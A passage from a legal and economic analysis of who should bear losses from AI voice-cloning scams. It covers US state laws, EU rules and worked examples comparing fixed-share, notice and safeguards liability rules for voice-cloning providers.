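The calls were meant to influence an election and took no money from anyone, but the case is a useful precedent for scams. The FCC could penalise Lingo without showing harm to any particular person, because Lingo had broken a specific duty. The money went to the government, so a similar penalty after a scam call would not refund the victim.

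### State laws that protect the speaker

Some states have passed laws against unauthorised clones. Tennessee's ELVIS Act prohibits making someone's voice available to the public knowing that they have not authorised it, and it protects private people as well as celebrities. It also covers software whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses, though a company offering a general voice-cloning service would say that the service's main purpose is lawful. Pennsylvania penalises people who create or distribute a "forged digital likeness" without consent, and treats the offence more seriously when they use the likeness for fraud.

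The Consumer Federation of America thinks Speechify has probably broken both laws. Its evidence includes a "Barack Obama voice simulator" that Speechify promoted. The group found no sign that Obama had consented to it.

These laws are a poor way to compensate scam victims. Tennessee's mainly protects the person whose voice was copied. If a scammer clones a grandson's voice and takes $5,000 from his grandmother, the grandson may have a claim even though his grandmother lost the money. Pennsylvania's law is a criminal statute, so the state would have to prosecute. Either law could still give companies a reason to improve their consent checks.

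### Labels and product liability in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative tools to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it. Businesses that use such tools to make deepfakes must generally disclose that the result is artificial. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but victims do not receive the money.

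The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but the EU changed several of the Act's dates in June 2026. In *The enforced technical mandate*, Romero-Moreno expresses concern that the rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply only from December 2027. That delay probably matters little for scam calls, because the Act does not classify voice cloning in general as high-risk.

Romero-Moreno also wants the law to require digital records of where audio and video came from, but acknowledges that scammers often remove them. Even a watermark that survived would help the person answering the phone only if the phone company or handset checked for it during the call.

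In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It would have helped them obtain evidence from companies and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm, though victims would still have had to show that the company was at fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

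The new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability and treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only for death, injury, property damage and data loss, and its preamble states that purely financial loss is not enough for a claim.

Suppose the retired teacher lives in Portugal and sends €8,000 to a scammer using a clone of a grandchild's voice. The teacher can't recover the €8,000 under the directive, however poor the voice-cloning company's safeguards were. If the shock caused a medically recognised psychological illness, the teacher could in principle claim compensation for the illness under the directive, but would have to prove that the service was defective and that the defect caused the illness. National negligence law might allow a claim for the money, though some countries restrict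 claims for purely financial loss.

The EU's coming payment rules are unlikely to fill this gap. They don't require a refund when a scammer poses as a relative. They also give banks a new right to recover refunds from hosting services, but that right probably wouldn't cover a company that only generated a voice clip.

### New duties for AI companies

Consumer groups mostly want legislators to write specific duties into law instead of waiting for the courts. In 2026, Consumer Reports' *Scams and Platforms* called for identity checks on people who use voice- and image-cloning services, monitoring for misuse, and strict deadlines for responding to fraud reports. Winters wants Congress to require proof of consent before a company lets anyone clone a real person's voice.

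Consumer Reports argues that Section 230 would not block such duties, because a company would be liable for its own failure to monitor rather than for what a scammer did. This argument is more convincing for identity checks, which happen before the user has created anything and so have little to do with publishing. A duty to find and block fraudulent scripts looks more like a duty to screen other people's speech, and companies would probably challenge it.

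Whether a voice-cloning company can afford identity checks depends on how thorough they are and how much each customer pays. The Consumer Federation of America says that Speechify could add them without substantial cost. A verification company quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Twenty dollars is about 9% of the $228 that Speechify charges for a year of its cheapest cloning plan, but 20 times the $1 that Consumer Reports paid Resemble AI for a clone. Cheap services might drop casual customers or stop offering clones of real people. A telephone check would cost less but would be easier for a scammer to pass.

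Duties on companies would also not cover people who run their own unmoderated versions of the software, which Winters' 2025 report calls harder to track. Romero-Moreno describes a similar problem with video. OpenAI closed its Sora video app in March 2026, but open-source systems with comparable abilities remain available. Safeguards at commercial services would therefore mostly stop scammers who want something quick and easy, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many scammers that is.

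Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reported in April 2026 that several federal bills deal with deepfakes, impersonation and fraud. Few seem to address consent to voice cloning. Two senators introduced the Senior Chatbot Protection Act in July. According to LeadingAge, an association of services for older people, it would require chatbot and voice assistant companies to disclose when a customer is talking to AI. That would do little to stop a scammer who downloads a cloned voice clip and plays it over the phone. The SCAM Act covers advertising platforms. Winters names bills on advertisements, scam reports, chatbots and payment delays, but no bill that matches the proposal on voice cloning. Legislators in nine states have introduced versions of a chatbot bill that the Consumer Federation of America helped to draft.

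Winters and Brookman also want Congress to reject any moratorium on state AI laws. Technology companies complain that they would have to follow different rules in different states, which is a real cost for a service that sells everywhere. Winters replies that Congress can set a national minimum if state laws conflict. A moratorium without such a minimum could block laws like Tennessee's while leaving companies with no federal duty to check that a speaker has consented.

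## A loss-sharing rule for AI providers, worked through

A rule that made voice-cloning companies pay part of scam losses could lead them to screen their customers, but only if investigators traced enough scams to each company or the law let companies avoid paying by adopting safeguards that work. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the many companies behind an AI system. The evidence on such a rule therefore comes from legal proposals, economic models and invented examples.

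### Lui and Miglionico's proposal

In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, the law academics Lui and Miglionico (2026) propose shared liability for Britain. The scammer, the developer of the deepfake software and the social media platform would each bear part of the victim's loss, depending on how much they contributed to it. Lui and Miglionico concentrate on developers and platforms because scammers are usually anonymous or abroad.

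A developer would be liable for negligence if it failed to take adequate precautions, such as confirming that people consent before the software copies their face or voice, and marking the output as synthetic. Developers would also need a licence before deploying their software. Lui and Miglionico ask how licensing could work when the same face-swapping software has both commercial and fraudulent uses, but they don't fully answer the question.

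Existing negligence law is a weak basis for the proposal. Lui and Miglionico cite a 2025 English case in which a court held that a bank may foresee harm to strangers once it knows that fraudsters have used one of its accounts, but that the bank owed those strangers no duty because its relationship with them was not close enough. A company that sold a voice clip is probably even further removed from the victim. Lui and Miglionico also argue that the EU's Product Liability Directive would make developers accountable for victims' losses, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Parliament would probably have to create the duty by statute.

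The proposal leaves courts to set the size of each share case by case. In June 2024, scammers took $50,000 in cryptocurrency in two hours with a deepfake of Elon Musk. They rebranded popular YouTube channels to look like Tesla's, streamed the video, and used a QR code to move viewers onto their phones. A court would have to decide how much of the $50,000 loss was due to the video software. Lui and Miglionico concede that dividing a loss this way is difficult, and that victims would struggle to prove which part of the process harmed them. A company would also find it hard to predict how much it could save by adding a consent check.

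### Three versions of the rule

A statute could be more definite. Under a fixed-share rule, the company would pay a set percentage of every loss that investigators trace to it. Under a notice rule, it would pay only if it ignored a warning about the account, much as the EU's recourse clause treats hosting services. Under a safeguards rule, it would pay only if it lacked named protections, as card networks charged American merchants without chip terminals.

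| Rule | What the claimant proves | How the company can avoid paying | Safeguard it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | The loss, and that the company's software made the clip | It can't | Any measure that costs less than it saves in claims |
| Notice | The same, plus an earlier, specific warning about the account | By showing that it acted in time | Complaint handling and account suspension |
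| Safeguards | The loss, and that the company's software made the clip | By showing that the named safeguards were working | The named safeguards only |

Suppose the retired teacher sends $10,000 after getting a voicemail in a grandchild's cloned voice, and the recording contains the company's watermark. The law sets the company's share at 25% of the loss. Under the fixed-share rule, the company owes $2,500 however careful it was. Under the notice rule, it owes $2,500 only if someone had already reported the scammer's account and the company had left it open. Under the safeguards rule, it owes $2,500 unless it can show that its consent check was working when the scammer made the clone. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, because it holds the records.

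The claimant could be the teacher, or a bank that had refunded the teacher and had a right of recourse. Banks would usually be better placed to claim. Dickinson points out that people who lose small sums have little reason to sue, which protects scammers who take a little from each of many victims. A bank could combine hundreds of small claims against the same company.

### When would the company screen its customers?

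Suppose scams using one company's clips cost victims $50 million a year. For $3 million, the company could screen its customers and stop 40% of the misuse, preventing $20 million in losses. Under a fixed-share rule, the company gains from screening only if it reduces the claims the company pays by more than $3 million.

| Losses traced to the company | Share it pays | Claims without screening | Claims with screening | Saving |
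|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| 20% | 75% | $7.5 million | $4.5 million | $3 million |
| 60% | 25% | $7.5 million | $4.5 million | $3 million |

In the first row, the company would spend $3 million to save $1 million, so it doesn't screen. If investigators can trace only 20% of the losses, the company has to pay 75% of those for screening to break even. If they can trace 60%, 25% is enough. Multiplying the two percentages gives the company's effective share of all losses from its clips, which has to reach 15% here because $3 million is 15% of $20 million.

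A safeguards rule that required this screening would work with a much smaller share. If the company screened, it would pay no claims, even for the $30 million of scams that screening misses. If investigators could trace 20% of the losses, the company would break even on screening with a share of 30%, instead of 75%. If they could trace 60%, a share of 10% would be enough. However, victims and their banks would bear all of the remaining $30 million.

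The law could rule out ineffective consent steps like Speechify's by requiring that safeguards work when tested. For example, they might have to block at least 95 of 100 attempts by testers to clone a person's voice using only a recording from social media.

Lui and Miglionico discuss legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar's more gradual approach, in which a party with a better safety score pays a smaller fraction of the loss. They doubt that anyone could collect the data to score anonymous scammers. Scoring a voice-cloning company would be easier, because a regulator could buy the service and try to misuse it. If the company's share of the loss fell with each improvement in its score, it would have a reason to go beyond the legal minimum.

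The notice rule would probably not lead the company to screen at all. Suppose a tenth of the losses, $5 million, come from accounts that someone has already reported. If the company closes those accounts promptly, it owes nothing, while scams costing at least $45 million a year continue. The rule would work better against a clone that a scammer reuses, such as a celebrity's voice in a series of advertisements, than against family-emergency calls, which need a new voice for each family.

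### Tracing, logs and watermarks

Investigators can trace more of the losses from some kinds of scam than from others. They can save a synthetic advertisement and check it for a watermark, but few victims record a telephone call. A company whose clips mostly end up in advertisements could therefore face many more claims than one whose clips scammers play over the phone, even if both companies' clips cause the same losses.

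The fixed-share rule could also make it profitable for the company to drop its watermark. If investigators could then trace only 20% of the losses instead of 60%, the claims against the company at a 25% share would fall from $7.5 million to $2.5 million. Dropping the watermark would therefore save it $5 million at almost no cost, whereas screening would save $3 million and cost $3 million.

Compulsory watermarks and logs would reduce this problem. A regulator could enforce them without waiting for a victim by buying a sample of clips, playing them over an ordinary telephone line, and checking whether the company could match each recording to the right account. An exact fingerprint of the file would fail this test because the line changes the sound, so the company would need a watermark or an acoustic fingerprint that survives the change.

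Logs intrude on privacy because they cover every honest customer. Romero-Moreno wants identity checks that retain no biometric data, and a permanent store of customers' voices would be hard to reconcile with that. A log of fingerprints and account details that the company deleted after about two years might be an acceptable compromise.

Economic theory gives some support to the safeguards rule when losses are hard to prove. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) models an online marketplace where some sellers offer original products and others offer copies, a few of them illegal. The marketplace decides how much to screen for illegal copies. The model compares two rules. Under strict liability, the marketplace compensates sellers of original products for profits they can prove they lost to illegal copies. Under the other rule, it owes nothing if it meets a minimum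 screening standard and removes the illegal copies it finds.

If sellers can almost never prove their losses, strict liability has nearly the same effect as no liability, so a well-chosen screening standard works better. Strict liability compares more favorably as proof gets easier. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, it was the better rule in more cases when the chance of proof was 15% than when it was 5%. Their comparison also depends on how much shoppers lose when there are fewer copies to buy. In the model, shoppers know which products are copies and often benefit from the lower prices, which has no parallel in a scam. The argument about proof doesn't depend on that feature, so it should carry over to scams fairly well.

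If so, a safeguards rule suits telephone scams better, because they are hard to trace. A fixed share is more promising for synthetic advertisements.

### Scammers who switch to open-weight models

Open-weight models are the obvious alternative for a scammer whom a company turns away, and they have become cheap to make as well as to use. Open-Sora 2.0, an open-source video generator that Romero-Moreno cites, cost about $200,000 to train, according to its developers.

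This weakens the case for liability but may not defeat it. Suppose 60% of the scams that the company blocks go ahead anyway with open-weight models. Screening then prevents $8 million in losses instead of $20 million, still well above its cost of $3 million. At 85%, screening prevents only $3 million and breaks even, and at higher percentages it costs more than it saves. The true percentage is unknown, and probably differs between a gang with its own programmers and a lone scammer who wants a quick clone.

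The company's claims fall by the same amount whether a blocked scammer gives up or uses other software, so a large effective share could make it spend too much. Suppose it could block another $10 million of scams for $6 million, and 60% of those would also go ahead elsewhere. Society would spend $6 million to prevent $4 million in losses. A company that bore all the losses from its clips would buy this measure because it would save $10 million. A company with an effective share of 40% would save only $4 million, so it wouldn't buy it. It would still buy the original $3 million measure, which would save it $8 million. If 40% of blocked scams stop rather than move elsewhere, an effective share of about 40% gives the company the right incentive.

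A statute could also cover companies that run open-weight models for customers over the internet. These companies have accounts and payment records, and could check consent and keep logs like any other provider. The original developer can't see how people use a model after they download it. Making the developer pay for scams by people who run the model on their own computers would therefore probably discourage it from releasing models rather than improve screening.

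### Companies too small to pay

Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose the company in the example has assets of $4 million, investigators can trace 60% of the losses, and its share is 25%. It owes $7.5 million without screening and $4.5 million with it, so it goes bankrupt either way and its owners gain nothing by spending $3 million on screening. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people and companies with few assets tend to take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

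A single fraud could bankrupt a small provider. Romero-Moreno describes a 2025 case in Hong Kong in which criminals used a clone of a finance manager's voice to steal $18.5 million in cryptocurrency. A 25% share of that loss would be about $4.6 million.

Compulsory insurance could help, as it does with drivers who could not pay for a serious accident themselves. An insurer that expected claims of $7.5 million from a company without screening and $4.5 million with it could charge about $3 million less if the company screened. The owners would then pay higher premiums every year they went without screening, and victims would have an insurer to pay them.

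This depends on the insurer being able to tell which companies screen properly. It could hire testers to try cloning voices without permission, as Consumer Reports did. If it charged every company the same premium, a careful company would save nothing. Insurers also have little claims history to base premiums on, so they might refuse to cover the risk or charge more than an honest small company could afford. Capping small companies' liability at a lower amount would keep more of them in business, but scammers could then concentrate on their services.

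AI providers could also pay into a common fund. Lui and Miglionico mention a proposal for stock exchanges to contribute to a fund that would pay claims when a single exchange could not. A similar fund for AI providers would help victims of voice-cloning scams get paid, but equal contributions would weaken each provider's incentive to prevent scams. If ten providers each paid a tenth of all claims, a provider that spent $3 million on screening and reduced claims by $3 million would save only $300,000 in contributions. Contributions would have to vary with each provider's safeguards or claims record.

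### Honest customers and too much screening

Like a merchant that pays for chargebacks, a company that pays for scams has a reason to turn away customers who are probably honest. Suppose it earns $20 from a typical customer, and a typical scammer causes $2,000 in losses. If its effective share of those losses is 15%, a scammer costs it $300 on average, so it gains by refusing any customer it thinks is more than 7% likely to be a scammer. If it bore the full $2,000, that threshold would fall to 1%.

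The company could ask customers who seem suspicious for proof of consent instead of refusing them. A parent cloning a child's voice for a family video could easily provide it by having the child read a sentence aloud. A film-maker recreating a dead actor's voice would need another kind of proof, such as permission from the actor's estate.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) examines when liability causes too much screening. In its model, a platform can't immediately tell honest firms from harmful ones. It charges them all the same fee and can pay for audits that detect and block some of the harmful ones. If harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do, suing them is enough. If they can't, the platform lets them in and does no auditing unless it is held liable.

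It could also raise its fee, which would drive out harmful firms if they valued the platform less than honest firms did. Scammers may well value a voice clone more than honest customers do, because a $5 clone can bring in thousands. In that case the company has to rely on screening.

Hua and Spier find that full liability can lead to too much auditing. Suppose a harmful firm causes $100 of harm each time it deals with a user and gains $40, while an honest firm causes no harm and gains $10. The platform charges each firm $10, the most that honest firms will pay. Blocking the harmful firm is worth $60 to society, the $100 of harm avoided minus the firm's $40 gain. A platform liable for the full $100 saves $90 by blocking the firm, after subtracting the lost fee, so it spends too much on audits. If it is liable for only $70, it saves $60, the same as the benefit to society.

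This result depends on counting the harmful firm's $40 gain as a benefit. That may be reasonable for a seller of risky but useful products, but it is much less reasonable for a scammer. Without that gain, blocking is worth $100, and full liability leads to slightly too little auditing in this example rather than too much.

In the main version of the model, the platform never blocks an honest firm by mistake. Hua and Spier consider such mistakes separately and find that they can justify *more* liability, because the platform loses a fee whenever it blocks an honest firm, which makes it reluctant to audit. But this assumes that the fee equals everything the honest firm gains. If a narrator would earn $500 from a voice clone that costs $5, the company loses only $5 by refusing the narrator. Liability could then make it refuse too many people, which is a better reason than the $40 to keep the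 company's share below 100%.

Their model also explains why market pressure does little for victims of voice-cloning scams. Shoppers who understand the risks and can see how carefully a marketplace checks its sellers pay less for goods on a dangerous site, which gives the site a reason to improve even if it isn't liable. But people who receive scam calls didn't choose the voice-cloning company, so it loses no business when they are defrauded.

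In an earlier paper, *Platform Liability Rules* (2023), Hua and Spier point out that more users bring a platform more revenue but also increase the harm. This is a further problem for the safeguards rule, because a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the scams that get through. The price of its clones doesn't reflect those scams, and it has no reason to limit its growth. Under a fixed-share rule, each new group of customers brings some expected claims, which the company would probably include in its prices.

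Some of the economic research supports platform liability more strongly. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that the usual case for broad immunity doesn't account for platforms' ability to profit from bad actors and, now, to monitor users automatically. Both points fit an advertising platform that earns thousands of dollars from a scammer. A voice-cloning company earns far less from each scammer, so the main reason for its weak checks is more likely to be the cost and inconvenience of better ones.

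### Shares too small to matter

A scam may involve two banks, an advertising platform, a telephone company, a voice-cloning company and a company whose AI wrote the script. Making all of them share the loss would give each a reason to act, but a party with a very small share may still do too little, like the bank in the earlier example that bore 30% of the loss.

Suppose investigators can trace 60% of the losses from the voice-cloning company's clips. If four companies split each loss equally, the voice-cloning company pays 25%, and screening saves it just enough to cover the cost of screening. If six companies split each loss, each pays about 17%, and screening saves the voice-cloning company $2 million, which is less than screening costs.

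The safeguards rule works better when shares are small. With the same 17% share, a company without the required screening would face $5 million in claims, and it could avoid them all by spending $3 million. The law could also charge the whole loss to the companies that lacked their safeguards, so that sharing it with careful companies didn't weaken the others' incentive. Australia proposes this for banks, telephone companies and platforms.

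Under a fixed-share rule, the law could instead charge more for the losses that investigators trace. If they could trace only 10%, the voice-cloning company would have to pay 150% of each traced loss to reach an effective share of 15%. The extra money could go into a fund for victims whose losses nobody can trace. The higher charge would be harsh on a company that investigators wrongly blamed, and Hua and Spier note that very large awards would cause a platform to close.

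### AI that only drafts text

Tracing is hardest when a scammer uses a chatbot only to write messages. Lui and Miglionico report that watermarking and automatic detection work poorly on short texts and translations, which are both common in scams. A scammer can also reword the text or use several chatbots in one conversation. Even if investigators identified the right chatbot, its contribution might be small, because the scammer could have written a less fluent message without it and still found a victim.

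Companies that make general-purpose models could argue for more protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their most advanced models, partly to encourage them to join a private system of oversight. A weaker version would presume that the developer isn't liable but let the victim overturn this with evidence. Neither version would block claims under statutes such as consumer protection law, so a loss-sharing statute could still apply.

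Courts may be willing to treat some AI text as the company's own. Lui and Miglionico report that in 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in its AI search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own content. But Google's system had produced those claims without anyone asking it to deceive. A scam message follows the scammer's instructions, so the same reasoning is less likely to apply.

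A fixed share makes little sense for such a company. So few losses can be traced to it that the percentage would have to be very high to affect its behaviour, and the company could respond by blocking ordinary requests for sales letters or investment advice. A notice rule is more suitable. Under this rule, the company would pay for later losses if it left an account open after a warning from a bank or the police. A single draft looks innocent, but once the company knows which account to check, it can see that the account is writing to hundreds of people as the same lonely engineer. The rule would encourage the company to investigate without requiring it to judge every message its customers write.
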